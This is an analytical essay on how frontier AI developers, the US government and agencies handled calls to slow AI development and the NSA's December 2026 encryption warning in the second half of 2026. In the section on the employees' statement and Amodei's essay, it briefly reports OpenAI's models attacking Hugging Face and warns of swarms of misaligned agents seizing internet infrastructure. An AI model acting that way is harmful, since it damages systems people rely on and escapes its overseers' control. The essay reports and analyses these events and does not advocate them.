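Most of this history is about treaties between governments, but the case closest to a group of frontier developers is what American nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island. Little radiation had escaped, but the public's trust in the whole industry fell and many planned reactors were cancelled. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants, compared their performance and put pressure on the weaker ones. After Chernobyl it became the model for a worldwide association. The companies seem to have been in something like an assurance game, because one operator's accident hurt them all. Their task was easier than that of AI developers because most American electricity companies then had regional monopolies, so a careful company had little fear of losing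 customers to a less careful rival.

Nine months is also a reason not to judge the response to July too soon. OpenAI announced a further pause in September, and several developers began openly calling for a slower pace. Even the pauses in July and August are weak evidence against Tan's model, in which developers race as fast after a limited disaster as before it. But a few weeks of partial restraint could just as well be a brief interruption.

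People sometimes act without a crisis. Eight chemical companies agreed to phase out PFOA after a government invitation, without a dramatic accident. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 was a scientific finding, and it helped because DuPont had developed profitable substitutes by then. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra after a test. In the last two cases, as in July, the evidence was specific and hard to dispute, and somebody had a remedy available. The Five Eyes agencies gave developers neither a specific finding about their models nor a remedy to adopt. A public body with both could issue a warning that developers would find much harder to ignore, without waiting for an accident.

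## The dispute over the pace of AI development, July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, developers, rather than officials, warned the public that AI was advancing too fast. They asked for restraint, but the United States government declined to impose it.

In June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI had already jointly called for laws to stop people from making biological weapons with AI. According to Semafor, they warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many biotechnology questions. Such laws would have cost the three companies little, because few customers pay for help with pathogens, and would have applied to all three equally.

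Executive Order 14409, issued that month, left model testing voluntary. Voluntary testing does little to reassure a cautious developer, because the rival it worries about most may also be the most likely to refuse. Amodei wanted the government to have the power to intervene when a model posed a serious risk. In his 10 June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

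### Employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece 2026). More than 1,200 people signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop technical and legal tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the tools for a coordinated slowdown do not yet exist.

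The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made the statement easier to sign. They included leaders at competing companies, among them Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

The signatories' added comments show that they agreed on little. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. A rival could learn from this that many people at other companies wanted a way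 to slow development, but not what would make those companies use it.

Outside researchers were cautious too. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They weren't sure that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm, so they recommended preparations that would be useful anyway, such as better technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other. If pacing became necessary, they would first specify the level of automation that poses a severe risk. Once AI research passed that level, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

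### What Amodei proposed and what his rivals accepted

On 12 September Amodei went further than the employees had, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helped build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

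By pacing, he did not mean that companies should stop training models. They would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its rivals did.
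2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this was legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The first step would supply the information that the second one needs, much as Fudenberg and Koh suggested.

Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. By 2026, models misbehaved in ways that researchers could study, and he thought another year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable argument against pausing too early, but waiting also made a joint precaution harder to sustain because far more business depended on AI in 2026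 than in 2023.

His rivals' replies were warm and mostly short. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and pledged that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he later qualified this, saying research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's first worry, because developers use new models internally, before release, to build better ones.

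According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Hassabis also expressed support, but there is no record of a pledge from him. So only one of the three rivals made a promise, which was to let outsiders watch rather than to slow down.

### Trump's refusal

President Trump rejected the slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that he dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. Chinese commentary was just as hostile, but for the opposite reason. The state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Both sides had something to object to in his essay, which called for slower American progress and continued export controls against China.

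Trump's dismissal also served as an official reassurance. A developer that believed him would lower its estimate of the danger. Even one that didn't could conclude that no law was coming soon, so it would have less reason to expect its rivals to hold back.

Several members of Congress thought Amodei was asking for too little. ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quoted Representative Ro Khanna, who wanted to ban self-improving AI and make developers criminally liable. Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could always turn off its models.

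### OpenAI's second pause

After partial pauses in August, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It later wrote that this had come at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

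On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Rivals can more easily see that a company has withheld a model than that it has stopped a training run, and the company loses sales by withholding it.

OpenAI representatives told reporters that month that the company had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing. No joint pause is on record. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay.

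### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quoted the principle behind the promises, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

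That principle does not solve the coordination problem. Gan concluded that the accord would not slow the race because a company can keep all four promises by itself, and none of them limits how fast it develops AI. The accord's main joint commitment is to meet regularly and develop common standards. The signatories did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a developer can't assume that a rival's audit was as strict as its own.

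The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

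On 3 December administration officials met the six companies again and set dates. The White House statement, as reported by CNA (2026) and by Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state outlet, contained these deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
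| | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor its models |
| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| | "Aim to have" a board committee meet to review its compliance |

(At the same meeting, the two sides repeated the government's reassurance about encryption.)

A common date helps because no company has to hire an auditor first and wait to see whether the others follow. Outsiders can check whether a company has named an auditor or published a roadmap. But a company can meet the December deadline for technical controls just by announcing when it will introduce them, and it can meet the January deadline with standards that are too low.

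### Two announcements on one day

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it acquires its basic abilities. The delay would last at least six weeks, and Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. No incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

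UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using the pause to move staff to safety and security. It had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities and was moving more than 100 other employees. It was also training sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay.

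Anthropic also adopted a rule that, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into more capable ones, though it may use it for safety work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements:

- Developers would assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
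- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and a regulator could block a dangerous one.
- Evaluators would work inside each company.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. A regulator could extend the wait.
- The law would slow frontier development itself, either by limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, or by blocking models above certain capability levels until their safeguards are good enough. Amodei preferred the second method.

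A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own statement. They wanted limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and said society could relax those limits as safety methods improved. They also wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each level of capability. They wrote that shared standards were essential so that progress could continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

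OpenAI proposed defining the levels by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, and promised to publish its own figures. Pachocki conceded that developers calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Even comparable figures would have mixed effects, because developers may race harder if they learn they are close. Amodei named the powers he wanted regulators to have, but OpenAI did not explain what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to UA.News.

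The next table sorts the main steps by how far they had got by early December.

| Step | Status | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI paused training and evaluation** | Done in September | No |
| **OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra** | Done, as reported in September | No |
| **Anthropic delayed pretraining** | Under way until at least January | No |
| **Anthropic's 14-day rule** | Adopted | No |
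| **Embedded evaluators at Anthropic** | Promised in September, begun by November | No |
| **Embedded evaluators at OpenAI** | Promised in September | No |
| **Controls and audits under the accord** | Promised by six companies, with deadlines | No, though all six share the dates |
| **Anthropic's June offer to slow down** | Promised | Yes, it applied only if every rival did the same |
| **Common limits on the pace of progress** | Proposed | Yes |
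| **A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days** | Proposed | It would bind every frontier developer |
| **OpenAI's limits on superintelligence** | Proposed | Yes, as shared standards |
| **Agreement with China on pace** | Proposed | Yes, and on governments |

Companies had taken only limited steps, all of which they could take alone. Everything that depended on rivals was still an offer or a proposal. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called Anthropic's June offer a promise that the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival was bound to refuse. Escape clauses can also let a company avoid keeping its commitments.

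### Whether developers need a law

The developers say they face a danger that none of them can act on alone without putting itself at too great a disadvantage. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each has good reason to ask for a law while it keeps racing, and doing both is not hypocritical.

Some of the autumn's events fit this explanation. OpenAI paused without knowing what others would do. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was putting off its next training run, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If such releases win customers who would otherwise have gone to a slower rival, they are what a cautious developer fears.

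Even the promise to admit evaluators seems to have weakened in practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi praises the developers for letting evaluators in but finds that they haven't provided full employee-like access, in order to protect their intellectual property. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Still, both companies held something back without a law, and Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need one to begin. The autumn's events suggest that a developer will give up some weeks, or one model, without assurances, but it's unclear how much more it would give up with them.

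A law was unlikely to pass quickly. After the November elections, Democrats held 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even united Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Voters might help, as four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, according to polling Wiblin cites. He thinks Congress could pass narrower measures sooner, such as requiring developers to protect their models from theft.

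### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules of their industry to suit themselves, often at the expense of new competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By September 2026 he was attributing calls for a slowdown to a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

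Beyond the insults, some critics made a serious argument that slowing or regulating AI development would favor the companies already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race can make AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it, so a slowdown that froze everyone in place would preserve its lead. Testing, audits and risk reports also cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so they burden the small one more. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected to Amodei's November plan on related grounds. He argued that only frontier developers can afford the lawyers, so they would end up writing the rules and keeping others out. He added that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about how to restrain the officials who would control it.

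Critics gained some evidence in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. An Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the text, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. An incumbent would usually welcome such an override, because one lenient federal rule is easier to comply with than fifty different state ones.

But Amodei's requests in November were odd for a company seeking protection. He wanted states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and he opposed weakening liability for companies that comply with the federal law. His preferred way of slowing frontier development would also affect the leading developer first, since that developer would be the first to reach each capability level. According to UA.News, economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the charge, because companies usually capture regulators over many years and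 mostly in private, whereas this argument was taking place in front of a wary public.

Journalist Reed Albergotti thought in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said about the danger (*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). He may well be right, but a company can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still draft a law that also benefits it.

### The stock market

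Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the largest on record. Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later. Sceptics see the warnings as advertising, because calling a product dangerously powerful also promotes its capabilities, and slowing down voluntarily makes a company look responsible to nervous investors.

Tech Trenches makes this case in the most detail. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date for pretraining or would see it begin. The company had told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft. That delay was listed among the risks before the offering and became an example of safety leadership afterwards. Anthropic also kept releasing new products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

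The prospectus also counts in Anthropic's favour, as Tech Trenches concedes, because a false statement in it carries legal risk. Some delay therefore probably happened. Anthropic also gave up sales by holding back the general release of some newer models until it got better at detecting misuse.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so we can't infer much from the rise, but it does make it hard to argue that investors punished the company for slowing down.

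Public shareholders may make restraint harder in the longer run. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Anthropic has to pay that 80% whether or not it is training a model, so every month of delay is more expensive. The article argues that quarterly forecasts to shareholders would add to the pressure. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, which is hard to explain if the warnings were only meant to sell shares.

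### The fear of losing to China

Trump's objection is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the danger will arrive anyway and a rival government will control the technology. This objection can be made without doubting the developers' motives.

Amodei shares much of this concern. He opposes a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wrote that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay is about 23% of a six-month lead and 12% of a twelve-month one, so one such delay would leave the United States ahead, but several in a row might not.

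He answers that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage and may greatly improve safety. Independent researchers from METR, who had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated in November that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that made no progress for six weeks would still advance about 77% further over a year than it had at the old speed. But METR did not measure how dangerous this speed was, and Chinese developers may be speeding up too.

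The part of the delay spent on security may even protect the American lead. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. If so, China would also get any better model that an American company trained before securing it.

The China argument is weaker against Amodei's third step, which aims to bind China too. He suggested starting with a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then moving to tests before release, and only then to a speed limit on self-improving AI. The White House had itself agreed to an incident hotline with China in September. Amodei admits that verification would be very difficult, but that is a reason to work on it before anyone needs it.

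### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

More essays won't help much. What developers choose when restraint becomes expensive would be better evidence.

Anthropic faces one such choice in January. If its safety work isn't finished and it extends the delay, it will lose ground to competitors just as shareholders begin to expect results. If it starts on time, outsiders can't tell whether it finished the work or just stopped waiting, unless somebody independent checks. The evaluators already working inside Anthropic could publish the planned start date, the actual start date and the tests the company had to pass in between. This would take almost no effort and would address much of Tech Trenches' complaint.

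The text of a bill would be better evidence of regulatory capture than anyone's motives. Signs of capture would include a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, protection from lawsuits for companies that comply, requirements that apply to developers far from the frontier, and rules that let companies choose their own auditors. The charge of capture would be much weaker if Anthropic lobbied in private for the same provisions that Amodei supports in public.

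To test whether coordination is really what stands in the way, a developer could make its rivals a precise offer. Anthropic might promise to extend its delay by three months if OpenAI and Google accepted the same delay and let evaluators confirm it. A leader that wanted to freeze the ranking might make that offer too, so the terms matter. It would be more convincing if the delay applied to whichever company first reached a given capability, since the leader would then expect to stop first. (Antitrust law could get in the way, and a developer that asked officials to convey the offer would at least show that it was serious.)

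When opponents of a speed limit cite China, the other policies they support help show whether China is their main concern. Someone mainly worried about losing the lead should favour strict security for model weights and tighter export controls, neither of which requires a slower pace, and should reconsider a speed limit if China accepted one that inspectors could verify. Someone who opposed all three would probably be objecting to regulation itself.

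## The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the operators of military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up the replacement of their encryption, because AI companies had made discoveries that affected the security of some systems in use. Late that day, eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a joint statement supporting the advice. The leading developers endorsed it together within hours, although they had not managed a joint pause all autumn.

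### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects messages, card payments and, as the cryptographer Chris Peikert explains in Zeteo's *Is AI About to Break Encryption?*, almost every connection in digital life. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but no ordinary computer can recover the primes from a large enough product in a useful time. Elliptic curve cryptography relies on a different calculation that is also easy to do and very hard to reverse. Both methods can also produce digital signatures, which show that a software update or a payment comes from its supposed sender.

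A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems with a method known since 1994, but nobody has built one yet. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains that cryptographers didn't wait for one because an intelligence agency can store encrypted messages today and read them once it has the computer, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". They began to develop post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should be unbreakable even by a quantum computer.

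The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three post-quantum standards in 2024. According to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*, ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The third standard is another signature method that uses different mathematics, in case ML-DSA fails.

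Switching to these standards is the precaution the NSA wanted. It takes a lot of engineering, partly because lattice methods send more data. Setting up a key takes 2,272 bytes with one version of ML-KEM and 64 bytes with a modern elliptic curve method (Patton and Schwabe, *Prepping for post-quantum*, 2025).

### From private disclosure to public warning

AI companies had been finding weaknesses in cryptography for months. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and another on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had also raised, but not resolved, the question of what researchers should do if a model broke a system that people depend on.

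The main events that followed were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **Some weeks before the rumours** | The NSA reportedly asks OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research |
| **27 to 29 November** | Rumours spread that an AI company has broken a major encryption method |
| **30 November** | Anthropic publishes four papers on lattices |
| **2 December** | The NSA warns of a "significant threat" |
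| | The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office deny an "immediate and widespread threat" |
| | Eight companies endorse the government's advice |
| **3 December** | The press reports the NSA's earlier request |

The rumours were about Anthropic's papers, at least at first. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) traces them to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and an Anthropic engineer. Aaronson wrote on the Friday of a coming breakthrough that would not endanger systems in use. On the Sunday, the engineer posted a link to the website of an unknown group of cryptographers.

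Anthropic's main result was a quantum method that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA "asymptotically faster" than earlier methods. This means it is faster once the keys are long enough, which may be far longer than anyone uses. For example, suppose one attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of length n, and another takes n¹⁰⁰. At n = 100, the first needs about 10³⁰ steps and the second 10²⁰⁰. The second becomes faster only when n is close to 1,000. Anthropic found that its method was dramatically slower than existing attacks at real key sizes, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026).

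The 21 researchers behind the website, who called themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group, agreed. They estimated that breaking today's standards this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told the American broadcaster NPR that the attack mattered only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth (NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026)).

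The review group expected others to improve the attack soon, and Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice that both standards use. Anthropic was therefore slightly less sure of the standards two days before the NSA urged people to adopt them quickly, advice the company would endorse. The review group still recommended adopting them, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources, as The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported. The group also recommended hybrid systems, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both.

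### What the agencies left out

The NSA's warning apparently concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's papers. An American official said so, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, but declined to say which companies had made it. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) linked the NSA's warning to warnings that frontier developers had given the government privately. The *Financial Times* attributed the alarm to unpublished breakthroughs by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) relayed press reports that the government had briefed the other six signatories and that they had asked it for more detail. That would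 fit with OpenAI and Anthropic having made the discoveries, but doesn't prove it.

Nor did officials say which encryption methods were affected. The NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several methods, some of which secure websites, software and cryptocurrencies. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the agency does not approve any of these methods for national security systems and did not describe any of them as broken. The NSA also accepted a larger version of RSA, with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that can't be upgraded yet. It would hardly have done so if it thought RSA had collapsed. (The headline of Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, therefore goes further than the NSA did.)

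Nobody outside knows whether the discovery needs a quantum computer. If it does, the danger still depends on hardware that may be years away. If an ordinary computer is enough, the danger could arrive as soon as somebody else works out the method.

Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's NCSC, confirmed there was a discovery and called it "new" and "valid", according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. He too saw no immediate danger. As of 4 December, no company or agency had published the discovery.

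### Why eight companies agreed so quickly

*US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (ETV Bharat, 2026) gives the text of the companies' two-sentence joint statement. The companies "strongly support" the government's guidance, urge organisations to adopt NIST's algorithms as soon as possible, and say they are helping others make the change, but they set no date and offer no money.

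The statement was at least more precise than the open letter of August, which called for making cyber defence "an immediate leadership priority", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). A company can look up NIST's algorithms and check whether it uses them, so the statement gave readers a clear idea of what would count as enough, which the Five Eyes agencies had not done in June.

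But the main reason for the quick agreement was probably that developers don't lose customers to rivals by supporting better encryption. In the two-developer example, leaving out the lost business lowers the threshold for joint precaution from 20% to 5%.

The level of danger at which developers support a precaution falls further when others bear most of the cost. The organisations that run the affected systems do most of the work of changing encryption. They have to find every place where they use an old method, and sometimes replace the equipment. Those that can't upgrade a system at once are supposed to isolate and monitor it, CBS News reported. Suppose the developers in the example bore only a twentieth of the cost, or 0.1 each instead of 2. They would then support the precaution at a danger of 0.25%. It is worth its cost to society as a whole only above 0.83%, so between 0.25% and 0.83%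 the developers would endorse a precaution that wasn't worthwhile.

An endorsement from companies that bear little of the burden is therefore weak evidence that the people who bear most of it should go ahead. Officials can find plenty of support in the industry for a warning that imposes needless work on everyone else. When a precaution is burdensome for developers, their resistance forces officials to justify it, but small hospitals are unlikely to resist the NSA in that way.

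Post-quantum migration is easier to justify than most precautions because the case for it doesn't depend on the secret discovery. NSA (2022) had announced post-quantum requirements for national security systems four years before the warning. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish migrating, though the most important systems had deadlines of 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures. In March Google had set itself a 2029 deadline, according to Time (2026), and Cloudflare soon adopted the same one.

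Several signatories could also gain business from the warning. Cloudflare already offers post-quantum encryption. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell computing services to customers who may prefer to buy an upgrade rather than build one. Cloudflare's shares rose by more than 10% after the warning and Anthropic's by more than 5%, as Tangermann reported, though other news was moving technology shares that week.

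The signatories also had a better reason to agree. A connection gets post-quantum protection only if the computers at both ends support the same method, so browser makers gain little from upgrading before websites do, and websites gain little from upgrading before browsers do. This is a real assurance game, and a shared standard largely solves it. A few large companies can also make much of the switch on everyone's behalf. Cloudflare reported in the spring of 2026 that over 65% of the traffic it received from human users had post-quantum encryption. A year earlier, Patton and Schwabe had put the comparable share at over 35%. The British government could therefore tell the public just to keep their devices up to date, according to Arab News, and leave the rest to banks and the makers of phones and browsers.

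That growth came before the warning, so the warning can't have caused it. The clearest sign that the warning had an effect is that Cloudflare brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*). Cloudflare chose this burden itself, and other companies can learn more from it than from the joint statement. But it wasn't a joint precaution, because nothing suggests that Cloudflare made it depend on what the other signatories did.

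The September warning was about Chinese companies that copy American models. This copying, which the agencies called "industrial-scale", hurt the developers' own business (NSA), whereas in December the developers were telling other people to spend money. A copier that loses access to one developer's model can open accounts with another developer, and a Chinese model trained on the answers of either model competes with both developers. Developers would therefore gain from telling each other which accounts look suspicious, and doing so wouldn't slow any of them down. The NSA's short notice of the advisory mentions no joint step of this kind.

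### Whether any developer accepted a limit

The eight companies promised nothing about their own models or research, even though some of the hazard came from that research and the NSA had apparently tried privately to restrain it.

*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their work on cryptography and to confine any further research to a small, separate team that coordinated closely with the NSA. Faisal notes that neither company nor the agency had publicly confirmed or denied this. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI had reportedly isolated its cryptography research before the request. If so, this self-imposed restriction is the closest that any developer is known to have come to accepting a limit.

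Anthropic published its lattice papers after the request, but this doesn't show that it refused to comply. The government had seen drafts, and according to the *Financial Times*, the NSA was worried about different work.

Such a pause would cost a developer much less than a pause in training, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't make their money by breaking codes and their models would keep improving in the meantime. But that continued improvement means a pause might achieve little. A model good enough at mathematics to find a weakness keeps that ability when its developer closes a research project, and a customer could later ask it to do the same work. To prevent this, the developer would also have to train the model to refuse or keep it from the public. Nothing in the reports suggests that the NSA asked other developers to stop, so a third company, in China or elsewhere, could make the same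 discovery.

There is also a case against stopping. Cryptographers learn to trust a method by trying to break it and failing. Vaikuntanathan wanted the people with the best AI models to keep trying, because he thought nothing else would make cryptography more trustworthy. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the review group urged AI companies to work with outside cryptographers. A small team that answers to the NSA would make that harder.

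The NSA protects American secrets but also collects foreign ones, so it may want to use a weakness before anyone repairs it. Cornelißen relays a report that the agency has spent months using AI to test encryption standards and keeps the results secret. The agency's public advice to upgrade is evidence against the suspicion that it wanted to keep this weakness for itself. Still, developers might find it easier to accept such a limit from a body that doesn't also break codes.

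### Two official messages on one day

The NSA warned of a "significant threat", while the three agencies denied an "immediate and widespread threat", and the difference confused many people. *Confused by warnings?*, an article on the technology site ITPro, concluded that the agencies couldn't agree. But it also quoted Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who thought that the two messages were "answering different questions". One was about whether attackers could read encrypted data now, and the other was about data they are storing to read later.

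An example with made-up numbers shows how both can be right. Suppose an attack will become possible in 12 years, and a hospital sends records that must stay secret for 10. Records sent in the next two years are safe, because they will no longer need to be secret when the attack becomes possible. Records sent after that are at risk until the hospital has changed its encryption. If the change takes four years and the hospital starts today, it exposes two years of records. If it waits three years to start, it exposes five. The hospital therefore has a reason to hurry now, even though the attack is not immediate.

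A shop whose records lose their value within a month has no such reason. Daniel Gardham of the University of Surrey told reporters that 2035 might be soon enough for "a small bakery down the road". Because the agencies issued two separate statements, a hospital could be reassured by the one meant for businesses like the bakery. The agencies could have avoided much of the confusion by putting both messages in one statement and sorting recipients by how long their data must stay secret.

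Nobody can use a future computer to forge a signature in the past, so an organisation mainly has to replace its signature method before forgery becomes possible. This may be why the June order allowed an extra year for signatures.

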